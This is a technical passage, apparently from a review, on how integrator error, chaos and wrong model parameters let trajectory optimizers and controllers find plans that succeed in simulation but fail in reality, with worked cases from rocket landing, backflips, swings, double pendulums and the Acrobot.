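A solver can also miss errors between the points it checks. Nie and Kerrigan (2025), in *Reliable Solution to Dynamic Optimization Problems using Integrated Residual Regularized Direct Collocation*, planned the flight of a rocket that has to climb as high as possible on a fixed amount of fuel. With ordinary collocation, the planned thrust oscillated wildly in the middle of the flight and broke its limits between the collocation points. Refining the grid from 100 intervals to 2,649 did not reduce the largest violation. The solver scored many of the oscillating plans better than an accurate solution, but they did much worse in a replay than it had reported.

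### Two goals for one landing

*Transcription-Induced Failure Modes in 6-DOF Rocket Landing Trajectory Optimization* (Sharma, Goh and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the choice of integrator matters by planning the same rocket landing with fourteen of them. (This Sharma is not the one whose variational integrator solved for its own step size.) Each plan uses 15 nodes, the grid size in recent NASA landing demonstrations. Fourteen numbers describe the rocket's mass, position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation. The planner chooses these numbers at each node, a thrust that stays constant within each of the 14 steps between nodes, and the flight time. That makes 253 unknowns, and some implicit integrators add several hundred more. The rocket has to stay within limits on tilt, speed, rotation and thrust, and touch down upright.

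The normal goal was to minimize fuel use. Sharma and colleagues based the adversarial goal on the standard bound on integration error. For a method of order p, whose error over a whole run shrinks as h^p, the error in one step is at most about a constant times h^(p+1) times the size of the motion's (p+1)th derivative. They therefore searched for landings that made this derivative as large as possible while still obeying every limit.

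Setting up that search could take minutes for each integrator, so they looked for a faster substitute and found that maximising fuel use gave similar trajectories. The maximum-fuel landing reached 91, 90 and 78 percent of the highest achievable value for p = 2, 3 and 4, while the minimum-fuel landing reached 5, 1 and 0.3 percent. An ordinary fuel-saving plan is therefore a very mild test of an integrator. A real mission wouldn't maximise fuel use, but a search that rewards speed or agility could produce similarly violent manoeuvres.

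To pass, a plan had to match the best known solution, which a high-order Gauss–Legendre method and a 12-stage explicit Runge–Kutta method had both found. The rocket also had to end within 0.01 scaled units of the planned landing point in a replay. The solver reported convergence for all fourteen integrators, but only seven produced plans that passed both checks with the minimum-fuel goal, and only three did with the maximum-fuel goal.

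In the table, RK stands for explicit Runge–Kutta methods and GL for Gauss–Legendre methods, each followed by its number of internal stages. GL1 is the implicit midpoint rule. BDF methods use several past states. AVF methods are energy-conserving discrete-gradient methods. The last column gives the result of a further test, in which each integrator computed the motion under the best known plan's controls.

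| Integrator | Order | Structure-preserving | Minimum fuel, both checks | Maximum fuel: found best plan | Maximum fuel: own plan passed replay | Maximum fuel: reproduced best plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BDF4, BDF6 | 4, 6 | no | failed | no | no | no |
| Implicit trapezoidal, TR-BDF2 | 2 | no | failed | no | no | no |
| AVF, two versions | 2 | yes | failed | no | no | no |
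| GL1 | 2 | yes | failed | no | no | no |
| RK38, RK5 | 4, 5 | no | passed | no | no | no |
| RK4 | 4 | no | passed | no | yes | no |
| Lobatto IIIA | 4 | no | passed | no | yes | yes |
| RK6 | 6 | no | passed | yes | yes | yes |
| GL2 | 4 | yes | passed | yes | yes | yes |
| GL3 | 6 | yes | passed | yes | yes | yes |

Three of the five structure-preserving methods failed every test, including the mild one that RK4 passed. All three are second-order, and their errors were too large with only 14 steps for the whole landing. Exact energy conservation helps little while the rocket's engine is running, because the rocket's energy should be changing constantly.

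RK6 is not symplectic, but it passed every test through accuracy alone. A high order did not guarantee success, since BDF6 is also sixth-order and failed even the minimum-fuel landing.

RK4 and Lobatto IIIA failed the maximum-fuel test for different reasons. RK4 could not reproduce the best plan, and the solver returned a less extreme landing that RK4 could compute accurately enough to pass a replay. Lobatto IIIA reproduced the best plan accurately, but the solver did not find it.

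### The length of a quaternion

The Lobatto failure came from how the planner stores the rocket's orientation. It uses a quaternion q, four numbers whose squares must add up to 1. When the rocket turns, q changes at the rate ½Ωq, where Ω is a matrix built from the rate of rotation. Ω is antisymmetric (flipping it across its diagonal reverses every sign), so the change is always perpendicular to q, and the true quaternion keeps its length.

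An explicit Euler step follows the tangent and leaves the sphere, just as it leaves the circle of a spring's motion. If the rocket turns at a rate r, each step multiplies the squared length by 1 + (hr/2)². The implicit midpoint rule evaluates the change halfway between the old and new quaternions:

q′ − q = ½hΩ(q + q′)/2.

The right-hand side is perpendicular to q + q′, so (q′ − q)·(q′ + q) = 0. This product is the new squared length minus the old one, so the length stays the same for any step size.

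The same argument works for a whole family of methods. A Runge–Kutta method computes the rate of change at several internal stages. It combines them with weights b_i to get the new state, and with coefficients a_ij to get the stages themselves. Let k_i be the rate of change at stage i. For any motion that should keep its length, the squared length changes in one step by

−h² Σ (b_i a_ij + b_j a_ji − b_i b_j) k_i·k_j,

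summed over all pairs of stages. The change is zero if every bracket is zero, which is also the condition for a Runge–Kutta method to be symplectic.

Such a method preserves every quadratic invariant, which is a conserved quantity made up of products of two state variables. Angular momentum and the energy of a spring are quadratic invariants, but the energy of an orbiting planet is not.

Gauss–Legendre methods satisfy the condition with any number of stages. GL2 has b_1 = b_2 = ½, a_11 = a_22 = ¼ and a_12 + a_21 = ½, which makes every bracket zero. The condition also shows why no explicit Runge–Kutta method is symplectic. In an explicit method, no stage depends on itself, so every a_ii is zero. The condition then forces every b_i to be zero, which would leave the state unchanged.

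Sharma and colleagues found that, along the best maximum-fuel landing, the quaternion's length drifted by about 10⁻⁴ under RK5 and Lobatto IIIA, and by about 10⁻¹² under GL2.

A drift of 10⁻⁴ matters because the solver enforces its equations to much tighter tolerances. The plan has to begin and end with a quaternion of length exactly 1. Under Lobatto IIIA, a violent manoeuvre changes the length along the way, so the solver probably has to reject it unless the changes cancel. Integration error here kept the optimizer from finding good solutions, whereas Sims's creatures benefited from it.

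Sharma and colleagues tested this explanation by rescaling the quaternion to length 1 after every step. With that correction, Lobatto IIIA found the best known plan, and the value the planner was minimizing fell by a factor of 2.6. This is the clearest evidence in the experiment that structure matters, because GL2 and Lobatto IIIA have the same order and both reproduced the best plan, but only GL2 found it without the correction.

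The comparison also shows that a programmer can sometimes get the same protection with little extra computation. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) calls the general problem constraint drift. A shorter step or a higher order reduces the drift without guaranteeing that the constraint holds, while projecting the state back onto the constraint removes it. Projection requires solving more equations at every step for a robot's joints, but for a quaternion it only requires dividing by the quaternion's length.

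RK4 and RK5 did not pass even with rescaling, while RK6 passed with or without it. Rescaling corrects the length of the quaternion but not its direction, so the rocket can still point the wrong way. It also does not correct errors in position and velocity. RK4's single-step error was up to about five times GL2's. RK5's single-step errors were about as small as GL2's, but its replay missed the landing point by a wide margin because the errors grew more from one step to the next than GL2's did. Sharma and colleagues leave a full analysis of that growth to later work.

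The study also compared solving times on landings where the rocket had to divert to one of six sites. The planner only had to find a feasible path, not one that saved fuel. More distant sites meant longer flights and therefore longer steps. On these sites, RK5 took nearly ten times as long as GL2. RK6 solved all six cases, but GL2 was up to twice as fast, even though GL2's equations give the solver about three times as many nonzero derivatives. GL2 therefore looks like the best choice for this rocket. But the study covers only one vehicle, one solver and one very coarse grid. With more nodes, some of the second-order methods would presumably pass too.

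### A false optimum under a Gauss–Legendre method

A much simpler problem defeats a method from the same family. Harzer, De Schutter and Diehl (2025), in *Integration Error Regularization in Direct Optimal Control using Embedded Runge Kutta Methods*, considered a quantity x that starts at 1 and decays at a rate u:

x' = −ux.

Here x' means the rate of change of x. The planner chooses a constant u between 0 and 30 to make x as large as possible after one unit of time. The answer is u = 0, which leaves x at 1.

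Harzer and colleagues covered the whole interval with one step of a four-stage Gauss–Legendre method, which has order eight. The solver stayed at u = 0 when it started there, but when it started from u = 10, it finished at u = 30, the worst possible choice. At u = 30, the true value of x is e⁻³⁰, or about 10⁻¹³, but the integrator returns about 0.27.

For this equation, the step can be written out in full. It replaces e⁻ᵘ by the fraction

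(1 − u/2 + 3u²/28 − u³/84 + u⁴/1680) / (1 + u/2 + 3u²/28 + u³/84 + u⁴/1680).

For small u the two agree very closely. But the fraction reaches a minimum of about 0.005 near u = 6, then rises again. Beyond this point, faster decay appears to leave more of x, so a solver that starts there raises u until it reaches the limit.

Gauss–Legendre methods are symplectic and preserve quadratic invariants, but that doesn't help here because x decays and the system has no quantity to conserve.

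The property that makes the method good for springs makes it bad at very fast decay. On a frictionless spring, a Gauss–Legendre step never changes the size of the oscillation, however high the frequency. The step multiplies the state by a fraction like the one above, with an imaginary number in place of −u. Such a fraction approaches the same limit for extremely fast decay as for extremely fast oscillation. Its size is always 1 for oscillation, so its size must also approach 1 for decay. As u grows, the four-stage method therefore returns a value closer and closer to 1, as if nothing had decayed.

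Harzer and colleagues found the same kind of false optimum with RK4 and with a three-stage Radau method, an implicit method that does damp very fast decay. The size of the error differs greatly between them. One RK4 step at u = 30 gives

1 − 30 + 450 − 4,500 + 33,750 = 29,671,

so the false optimum beats the true one by a huge margin, and even a solver that tried every value of u would choose it. For the Radau method, x rises to only about 0.06, near u = 18. With Gauss–Legendre, the false value of 0.27 is still below the true optimum of 1, so it traps only a solver that starts in the wrong place. What limits the damage in the two implicit methods is their stability, which prevents a decaying quantity from growing.

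### Charging the planner for its errors

Harzer and colleagues propose adding the estimated integration error to the planner's objective. An embedded Runge–Kutta pair computes a more accurate and a less accurate result for each step from almost the same evaluations. The difference e between the two results estimates the error, as in the method Sims used. The planner uses e to calculate a penalty instead of shortening the step. The penalty is about (e/e_max)², where e_max is roughly the largest error the designer will accept. On the decay problem, with e_max = 0.2, the solver reached u = 0 from any starting point.

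They then planned the flight of a hang glider over a thermal updraft. The glider starts at 1,000 metres and has to travel as far as possible before it descends to 900 metres. The planner sets the glider's lift in each of 30 intervals, and the best possible distance on this grid is 1,247 metres. With Heun's method and no effective penalty, the planner moved the controls violently, and the replay looked nothing like the prediction. The large integration errors had improved the score. With a tight penalty, the planner chose gentler controls, and the replay matched the prediction quite well.

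The Radau method gave consistent plans without a penalty but took 1.2 milliseconds per solver iteration. Heun's method with the best penalty was faster, at 0.4 milliseconds, but lost about 3 percent of the score, equivalent to roughly 40 metres of flight.

Unlike a conservation law, this kind of penalty also works in decaying or strongly driven systems, but it makes the planner avoid some good motions just because they are hard to compute. The estimate also describes the error of the less accurate result. A false optimum can survive if both results are wrong in the same way, as Harzer and colleagues warn, and an optimizer may well find such a case.

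Nie and Kerrigan use a related penalty on how far the planned motion departs from the equations of motion across each interval. On their 100-interval grid, the penalty reduced the largest violation of a limit from 24.1 to 0.036.

### Planning backflips

Conservation should help a planner more when a robot is airborne. Its motors can't change its angular momentum in the air, so it can't easily correct an error made at takeoff. In *High Accuracy Aerial Maneuvers on Legged Robots*, Beck, Nguyen and colleagues built a planner around a variational integrator and used it for triple backflips on a simulated A1, a four-legged robot.

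The first test used a double pendulum that had to swing from hanging to upright in 2.5 seconds. The plan made with Euler's method failed when replayed. Without any motor torque, Euler's method produced an energy error of 3.1 joules over that time, or 28 percent of the pendulum's initial energy, compared with 0.014 joules for the variational method. The Euler plan relied on the extra energy and therefore applied too little torque.

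For the backflips, the robot jumped off platforms 2 to 2.5 metres high and spent 0.9 seconds in the air. Beck and colleagues ran each plan in a finer simulation, with a controller that kept the joints close to the planned angles, and compared the landing with the prediction.

| Triple backflip, 10-millisecond steps | Euler planner | Variational planner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error in body angle at landing | 98° | 12° |
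| Error in foot position | 18 cm | 9 cm |
| Average solving time | 4.5 s | 5.1 s |

With the Euler planner, the robot hit the ground head first. Across different numbers of time points, the variational planner cut position error by a factor of 2 to 3 and orientation error by a factor of 5 to 10. On a two-legged robot, reducing the time step to 5 milliseconds brought the variational planner's angle error below 5 degrees for a single backflip and below 1 degree for a double, while the Euler planner's errors stayed above 20 degrees.

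These results don't show how much of the improvement came from conservation, because the variational integrator also has a higher order of accuracy than Euler's method (second rather than first). Beck and colleagues leave hardware tests and a comparison with Runge–Kutta methods to future work.

The integrator used for the backflip is the implicit midpoint rule, apart from small differences in how it handles outside forces. This is the same method, GL1, that failed every test of the rocket landing, but the backflip plan had about 170 short steps, while the landing had 14 long ones.

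A comparison of two structure-preserving integrators suggests that accuracy also matters a good deal. *On the Benefits of Surrogate Lagrangians in Optimal Control and Planning Algorithms* (De La Torre and Murphey, 2017) tested two variational integrators in the same planner. One was a standard second-order method. The other used an altered Lagrangian (kinetic minus potential energy) to cancel the leading error, which raised the order to four. On a cart carrying a double pendulum, with a step of 0.25 seconds, the error in one angle after 20 seconds was 0.40 radians for the standard method and 0.05 for the fourth-order method. The standard method's plans became useless at a step of 0.41 seconds, and the fourth-order method's at about 0.6 seconds.

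Variational plans have also worked on a real robot. In *Contact-implicit trajectory optimization using variational integrators*, Manchester, Doshi and colleagues (2019) planned gaits for HAMR, a four-legged robot that weighs 1.5 grams. At two strides per second, it covered 9.77 millimetres per stride, which was close to the 10-millimetre goal and 26 percent better than the best hand-tuned gaits. A planned jump reached 9.96 millimetres, against 4.72 for the hand-designed jump the planner started from. At 30 strides per second, the robot covered only 4.24 millimetres per stride. The plans were realistic enough to be useful, but because the baseline was hand tuning, the experiment can't separate the effect of the integrator from the benefit of planning itself.

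### When symplecticity helps in optimal control

Planners can also use an indirect method, solving the Hamiltonian system formed by the conditions for an optimal motion rather than searching over controls. Its Hamiltonian includes extra variables that measure how the best score would change if the state changed slightly, so it is generally not the machine's energy.

For such systems, Chyba and colleagues found a large advantage for symplectic integrators only near an unstable equilibrium. Motion near that point is slow, so a small error in how closely the path approaches it causes a large error in timing. Störmer–Verlet keeps the path on an almost closed curve that returns to the same distance from the point each time. The ordinary second-order method spirals outward, so it misses the slow region and moves on too soon. It completed more than one and a half cycles in the time the true path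 completes less than one. In the simplest version of this problem, Chyba and colleagues say, any time-symmetric method would do as well, even if it isn't symplectic.

In their spacecraft transfer, the path doesn't oscillate, so errors in the Hamiltonian can't cancel. For the submerged body, the implicit midpoint rule was twice as accurate as the ordinary method, but they attribute this to a smaller error constant. Anahory Simoes, Barbero Liñán and colleagues concluded in *Retraction maps in optimal control of nonholonomic systems* (2025) that whether symplectic methods do better usually depends on the problem.

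A rocket landing is much more like the spacecraft transfer than like the problem with the unstable equilibrium. It is short, the engine fires throughout, and the rocket doesn't repeat its motion. Good long-term energy behaviour hardly matters over 14 steps, which helps explain why RK6 didn't need it. But the quaternion's length has to be right at the end of even a short flight.

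## A swing and a double pendulum: correct energy at the wrong time or place

A rocket landing planned in 14 steps ends before small timing errors can build up. In a longer simulation, errors that violate no conservation law can put a body in the wrong place with almost exactly the right energy, as happened with the orbiting planet. On a swing, this is phase error, an error in when the motion reaches a given point, and it grows slowly and predictably. On a double pendulum, tiny errors can grow exponentially until the simulated path no longer resembles the real one.

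### A swing that runs fast

For small oscillations, a swing behaves like the mass on a spring. Each Störmer–Verlet step carries its state around a closed curve, but slightly too far. Chin and Scuro, in *Exact evolution of time-reversible symplectic integrators and their phase error*, work out the exact frequency of the simulated motion. It exceeds the true frequency w by the factor

(2/(wh)) arcsin(wh/2) = 1 + (wh)²/24 + …

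At wh = 0.1, the simulated swing runs 0.042 percent fast. It gets half a period ahead after about 1,200 periods, which is 40 minutes for a swing with a 2-second period. It is then at one end of its arc when the real swing is at the other, although its energy is still within 0.25 percent of the correct value.

Chin and Scuro consider phase the most serious error in periodic motion, because the energy error cancels after every period while the phase error accumulates. Conserving energy exactly doesn't prevent this. The implicit midpoint rule conserves the energy of a spring, but for angular frequency w and time step h the simulated oscillation runs slow by a fraction of about (wh)²/12. At wh = 0.1, it is half a period behind after 600 periods.

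Suppose a robot hanging from the swing has to catch a ball that crosses the lowest point of the arc at a fixed time and stays within reach for 0.1 seconds. The planner can only choose when to release the swing, about 100 periods earlier. The simulated swing reaches the ball 0.083 seconds sooner than the real one would, so the planner releases it 0.083 seconds too late in order to put the simulated arrival in the middle of the ball's crossing. The real swing then arrives 0.033 seconds after the ball has gone.

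Two swings with the same frequency and time step would have the same timing error, so they would still meet. The mismatch appears when one object follows an outside clock, as the ball does, or when the frequencies differ. A search that can choose stiffness can also exploit the error directly. Under Störmer–Verlet, a joint flaps 4.7 percent too fast at wh = 1 and 32 percent too fast at wh = 1.9, so a score for rapid flapping would favour stiff joints even though their energy never drifts.

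Timing also matters in ordinary robot work. *Chronos Policy* (2026) includes a task where a robot picks objects from a conveyor belt whose speed varies. The paper tests controllers with different sensing rates and with delays before they observe or act, and it also varies the timing during training. This should make a controller less likely to rely on one fixed timing in the simulator.

### More accurate clocks

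Higher-order methods greatly reduce phase error. The table uses Chin and Scuro's coefficients and compares the methods at equal work, three force evaluations per tenth of a radian of phase.

| Method | Order | Evaluations per step | Frequency error | Periods until half a period out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Störmer–Verlet | 2 | 1 | 46 parts per million, fast | 11,000 |
| Forest–Ruth | 4 | 3 | 6.6 parts per million, slow | 76,000 |
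| Chin's forward method | 4 | 4 | 0.04 parts per million, fast | 12 million |
| McLachlan | 4 | 4 | 0.03 parts per million, slow | 18 million |
| Blanes–Moan | 4 | 6 | 0.02 parts per million, slow | 23 million |

The four higher-order methods are all symplectic and have the same order, but their timing errors differ by a factor of up to 300. Chin and Scuro caution that a method must do well on a swing, but that this is not enough because the swing's motion is so simple.

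Some methods compute the timing of periodic motion more accurately than their order suggests. If the leading error amounts to a change of coordinates, it shifts the computed positions within each period but does not change the length of the period. *Forward Symplectic Integrators and the Long Time Phase Error in Periodic Motions* shows that a method of order n can then have a phase error of order n + 2.

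One can also change the physics slightly to compensate for the integrator. De La Torre and Murphey did this with an altered Lagrangian for a cart with a double pendulum. For a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, the same alteration replaces m with m − h²k/12 and k with k + h²k²/(12m), which raises the frequency just enough to cancel the midpoint rule's lag.

The test used four coupled, undamped oscillators with motors acting on two of them. The uncorrected method is equivalent to the implicit midpoint rule, which makes only timing errors on such a system. But when its plans were replayed with an exact solution, they became much worse as the time step grew. The corrected method's plans were nearly as good as those made with the exact solution. Timing error alone can therefore spoil a plan, even when the energy balance is perfect.

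### Why accuracy buys little time in chaos

Two double pendulums that start almost alike can soon move quite differently. The Lyapunov exponent, L, measures how fast. While the difference is small, it grows on average in proportion to e^(Lt), so a positive L means that the motion is chaotic, provided it stays within a bounded region. An initial error ε, as a fraction of the size of the motion, reaches full size after a time of about

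ln(1/ε)/L.

Making ε ten billion times smaller adds ln(10¹⁰)/L, or about 23/L, to the time before the error reaches full size. If L is 2 per second, that is less than 12 extra seconds. Double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so rounding error alone would reach full size after about 18 seconds. The formula does not include energy or momentum, because two paths can have identical energy and still separate.

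In *Comparison of Very Smooth Cell-Model Trajectories*, Hoover and Hoover (2015) compared integrators on a particle moving among fixed, repelling obstacles, a system with an L of about 0.7. They ran six of the methods in double precision with a step of 0.001 and recorded how long each computed path stayed within 0.01 of an accurate reference.

| Integrator | Path accurate until time | Energy error at that time |
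| --- | --- | --- |
| Störmer–Verlet | 18 | 7th decimal place |
| Symplectic, Monte Carlo coefficients | 31 | 13th |
| Symplectic, fourth order | 34 | 12th |
| Runge–Kutta, fourth order | 35 | 13th |
| Symplectic, sixth order | 36 | 14th |
| Runge–Kutta, fifth order | 37 | 14th |

The best method had an energy error about ten million times smaller than Störmer–Verlet's. The formula predicts that this improvement would add ln(10⁷)/0.7, or 23 units of time, and it added 19. Structure preservation made no visible difference, since the symplectic and Runge–Kutta methods lost accuracy at the same rate.

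Two popular checks failed to detect the wrong paths. Energy conservation looked excellent throughout, and when the simulation was run backwards from time 47, Störmer–Verlet returned to within 0.01 of its starting point, although its path had been wrong since time 18. Hoover and Hoover conclude that only convergence, in which the answer stops changing as the step shrinks, can validate a path. With an eighth-order method and about twice as many digits of precision, one coordinate at time 50 was 0.134 for a step of 0.001 and −0.326 for a step ten times shorter, and it settled at −0.357 as the step shrank further.

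This kind of accuracy is possible but takes a lot of computation. *On the mathematically reliable long-term simulation of chaos of Lorenz equation* (2013) simulates a simple chaotic model of convection up to time 10,000. According to Hoover and Hoover, Shijun Liao needed 4,180-digit arithmetic to follow the model that far. *Simpson variational integrator for nonlinear systems* (2025) tests a structure-preserving variational method on a chaotic double pendulum. No exact solution exists, so the test relies on fourth-order Runge–Kutta with a very small step and 64-digit arithmetic to establish where the pendulum should be.

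### How a search selects lucky plans

Suppose a double pendulum with L = 2 per second follows a fixed plan of motor commands and has to pass its tip through a small hoop after 30 seconds. By then, rounding errors have grown as large as the motion itself, so success is effectively a matter of chance. If one plan in 1,000 gets through the hoop, a search of 10,000 plans will find about ten that do. A simulator that repeats its arithmetic exactly will reproduce those successes every time, but on a real pendulum each plan still has about a one-in-1,000 chance.

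The search can benefit from the errors just by trying many plans, even if it can't control them. For example, if 10,000 equally good plans have scores that vary randomly with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring plan will typically score almost 40 points above average.

Evolutionary robotics has the same problem with random test conditions. *Robust Optimization through Neuroevolution* (2018) notes that the best-scoring solution in a run has typically met favourable conditions and does much worse in others. It recommends retesting candidates in new conditions before choosing one. In *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026), the researchers scored simulated robots on only six episodes during evolution, chose a champion from the last ten generations with 12 fresh episodes, then tested it on another 100. The last test matters because the champion's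 score on the 12 episodes used to choose it reflects some luck.

Pilat, Suzuki and Arita found that rounding alone can produce such luck. In *Dealing with rounding error problems in evolutionary physical simulation* (2012), they changed the starting position of a simple virtual creature and scored it by the distance it travelled. The starting position should make no difference on a uniform floor, but computers round large coordinates more coarsely than small ones, and over long tests the resulting errors caused large differences in the score.

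Trained neural networks can be just as sensitive. In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) examined controllers from three common training methods on seven simulated tasks. Tilting a two-legged walker's torso by 0.0005 degrees at the start changed its total reward and, after about 50 control steps, markedly changed its motion. All three methods produced chaotic motion in the walker and in a running robot called Cheetah, even though the controllers performed well on average.

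Contact often amplifies small differences. *PhysLDM* (2026) describes five simulations of a soft tennis racket falling to the floor, run from byte-identical inputs. Graphics processors add numbers in varying order, which changes the rounding, so the runs differed by up to 0.02 millimetres after one step. They stayed close until impact, then ended between 10 and 51 percent of the racket's size apart. When initial rotations of 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻² radians replaced the rounding differences, the spread was about the same, because even the smallest rotation could change which part hit first and how the racket came to rest.

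Most objects were less sensitive. Across 300 scenes with objects about a metre across, the median difference between the final positions of two runs was 1 millimetre. In 71 scenes, the runs ended more than 1 percent of the object's size apart. Many contact simulations can therefore be used for planning, but the sensitive ones have to be identified.

### Shadows and statistics

Structure-preserving methods are easier to defend than the errors in individual paths suggest, because a computed path that is wrong for its own starting state may still be close to a true path from a slightly different one. Mathematicians call that true path a shadow. *A Conjecture about Molecular Dynamics* contrasts shadowing with backward error analysis, which changes the Hamiltonian instead of the starting state.

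*Numerical methods for Chaotic ODE* (2025) argues that locally accurate solutions typically have long shadows, and that a small change in starting conditions is easier to accept than a change in physical law. But the strongest guarantees apply only to hyperbolic systems, in which the directions that stretch errors stay clearly separate from those that shrink them. *Artificial Intelligence, Chaos, Prediction and Understanding in Science* (2020) notes that most chaotic systems of physical interest are not hyperbolic. *Shadowing high-dimensional Hamiltonian systems* finds shadows for simulations of bodies moving under gravity, but explains that there is no reason to expect Hamiltonian systems in general to be easy to shadow. A shadow can also end abruptly in a "glitch".

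A shadow can also be a true solution that nobody would observe, like a pencil balanced on its point. According to *On the probability of finding a nonphysical solution through shadowing* (2020), even irregular paths that look typical of a chaotic system may be unphysical in this sense.

If a chosen plan's shadow succeeds, that shows success is physically possible but not that anyone could repeat it, because the robot starts at the planned state rather than at the shadow's. With L = 2 per second, ending within a centimetre of a particular path after ten seconds requires a starting error below about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, which is less than the width of an atom.

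The case for symplectic methods is stronger for averages than for individual paths. A symplectic method can produce different kinds of motion in about the right proportions even when each path is wrong, because it preserves area and, where its energy bound holds, stays near the right energy. This is why molecular dynamics programs can use Störmer–Verlet for large molecules whose individual paths could never be predicted.

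Getting the energy right matters especially for a double pendulum. Cabrera, Leonel and Marti (2023), in *Regular and chaotic phase space fraction in the double pendulum*, found mostly regular motion at low and high energies and abundant chaos at intermediate energies. An integrator that slowly adds energy could turn a predictable pendulum into a chaotic one, but an integrator with bounded energy error largely prevents this.

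Conservation alone does not guarantee accurate statistics. *On the mathematically reliable long-term simulation of chaos of Lorenz equation* cites results showing that for some chaotic systems there is no fundamental reason to trust even long-run averages. Even accurate statistics do not validate a plan that a search selected because it was exceptional. In the hoop example, they would show a success rate of one in 1,000, which is a good reason to reject the winning plan.

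Training can use the whole distribution of outcomes instead of one score. In *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026) prove that this distribution changes smoothly with the starting state, even when single paths separate exponentially, if the system has enough noise and the score discounts distant rewards enough. A fully observed deterministic simulator does not meet this condition in its chaotic regime, so adding realistic noise during training helps make scores reflect behaviour rather than one run's rounding errors.

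### Reruns, feedback and shorter plans

Rerunning a plan from a slightly different starting state exposes it if it depends on amplified error. If 100 fresh reruns all succeed, the true failure rate under those variations is probably below about 3 percent. The reruns have to be new because a search that scores every plan on the same 100 variations can adapt to them. Where the motion isn't chaotic, the variations also need to be as large as the errors expected on the real robot.

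Changing the starting state does little to reveal phase error, because the simulated motion runs too fast in every run. Halving the time step reveals it, because Störmer–Verlet's timing error falls to a quarter. In the catching example, the planned catch would then fail in the simulation too. The time step can also affect the score itself. In *PhySA* (2026), a humanoid controller trained with a coarser physics step had larger spikes in measured acceleration at contact, and these dominated its smoothness measure, even though it made decisions as often as the controller trained with a finer step. A comparison between step sizes should therefore cover the motion as well as the score.

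Rerunning a simulation unchanged is a weak test of its result. In *GPUSimBench*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) simulated a ball rolling into 27 stacked cubes in seven programs. Genesis and MJX, a version of MuJoCo, gave identical results every time, but their cubes ended an average of 4.8 and 4.0 centimetres, respectively, from matched positions in a real experiment. Isaac Lab and ManiSkill gave different results for 16 parallel copies of the same scene, but rerunning the whole batch reproduced those results exactly. In those two programs, rerunning a batch could confirm a plan that would fail in a different position in the batch.

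A memorized sequence of actions is especially vulnerable to small changes. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes the Brute, an algorithm that learns such sequences without using what is on the screen, exploiting the fact that Atari games repeat exactly. The paper's remedy is "sticky actions", which sometimes repeat the previous action and so distinguish memorized sequences from controllers that respond to the game.

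Feedback also helps on the swing and the double pendulum. A robot that measures the swing's position once per period has to predict only the next period, so its timing error is less than a thousandth of a second instead of 0.083 seconds. In a chaotic system, feedback can make L negative, so small errors shrink. Young and Pugeault found this with two of their three training methods on simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The walker results show that feedback does not always make L negative.

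They then added a training penalty for predicted futures that spread apart. On the walker's standing task, this reduced L from 0.169 to 0.065 per control step, while the reward fell only from 973 to 962. By the formula above, rounding error would take about 560 steps to reach full size instead of 220. Without the penalty, making the initial error ten billion times smaller would have added only 136 steps. For walking, L fell only from 0.161 to 0.141.

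When L stays positive, planning over shorter periods limits how far the error grows. If sensors locate a one-metre double pendulum to within a millimetre and L is 2 per second, the error grows to a centimetre in about 1.2 seconds and to a metre in about 3.5. A planner can still work if it measures the state and replans every second, before the error reaches a centimetre.

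## An Acrobot with the wrong mass: physics that is conservative but false

Replanning every second keeps small errors from growing, but if the model has the wrong mass, every new plan is based on that mistake, even when the integrator conserves energy exactly.

The Acrobot, a common test problem in reinforcement learning, is a double pendulum that hangs from a fixed pivot and has a motor only at the elbow, the joint between its two links. A controller has to swing it up. In the version distributed with Gymnasium, a standard collection of training environments, each link is 1 metre long and has a mass of 1 kilogram, with its centre of mass halfway along. Measured from the height of the pivot, the energy in joules of the arm at rest in the upright position is

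E = 4.9 m₁ + 14.7 m₂,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two links. The correct value is 19.60 joules.

*Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael, 2026) examines models in which m₂ is wrong. When m₂ is too large by 10, 30, 100 and 300 percent, the upright energy is 21.07, 24.01, 34.30 and 63.70 joules. Each model still obeys the laws of mechanics. The one with m₂ = 1.3 is an exact model of an Acrobot with a heavier second link. Its energy stays constant in free motion and otherwise changes by the work the motor does. A conservation check on the model alone therefore passes for every value of m₂.

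Shortening the time step doesn't help either, because the computed motion then converges to the exact motion of an Acrobot with the wrong mass. It does expose some other faults, such as a missing force. Gymnasium includes an Acrobot variant that omits one of the speed-dependent forces, and its energy drift levels off near 0.017 percent however short the step.

### What a planner gains from a heavy link

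Suppose the arm starts upright, falls with its elbow held straight, and hits a peg at the bottom. The planner's score is the energy of the impact. The real arm delivers 39.2 joules, but the model with m₂ = 1.3 predicts 48.0, and an energy-conserving integrator would reproduce that false figure exactly. If the peg takes 45 joules to break, a plan that breaks it in the model would fail on the real arm.

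The last column of the table comes from a training experiment described below.

| Second mass in the model | Upright energy | Energy of the blow | Excess over the real blow | Average return in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| correct | 19.60 J | 39.2 J | none | −91.3 |
| 10% too large | 21.07 J | 42.1 J | 7.5% | −90.8 |
| 30% too large | 24.01 J | 48.0 J | 22.5% | −88.6 |
| 100% too large | 34.30 J | 68.6 J | 75% | −90.8 |
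| 300% too large | 63.70 J | 127.4 J | 225% | −100.5 |

Unlike Sims's swimmers, the planner can't collect this gain repeatedly. In the model with m₂ = 1.3, lifting the arm back up also takes 48.0 joules, so a full cycle gains nothing. The planner gains from the error only if the score covers just one half of the cycle, for example because the arm starts raised. A model that is too light gives a false gain in the other half, when the arm is lifted. If the real m₂ is 1.3 and the model has 1.0, the planner calculates that a swing-up takes 39.2 joules, which leaves the real arm 8.8 joules short.

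With one wrong mass, whether the error favours the planner is a matter of luck. With many options, each with its own error, a search tends to select one whose error is favourable. If a robot can strike with any of ten tools, and its model has each tool's mass slightly wrong, a search for the hardest blow will tend to pick a tool whose mass the model overstates.

### Training that tolerates the error

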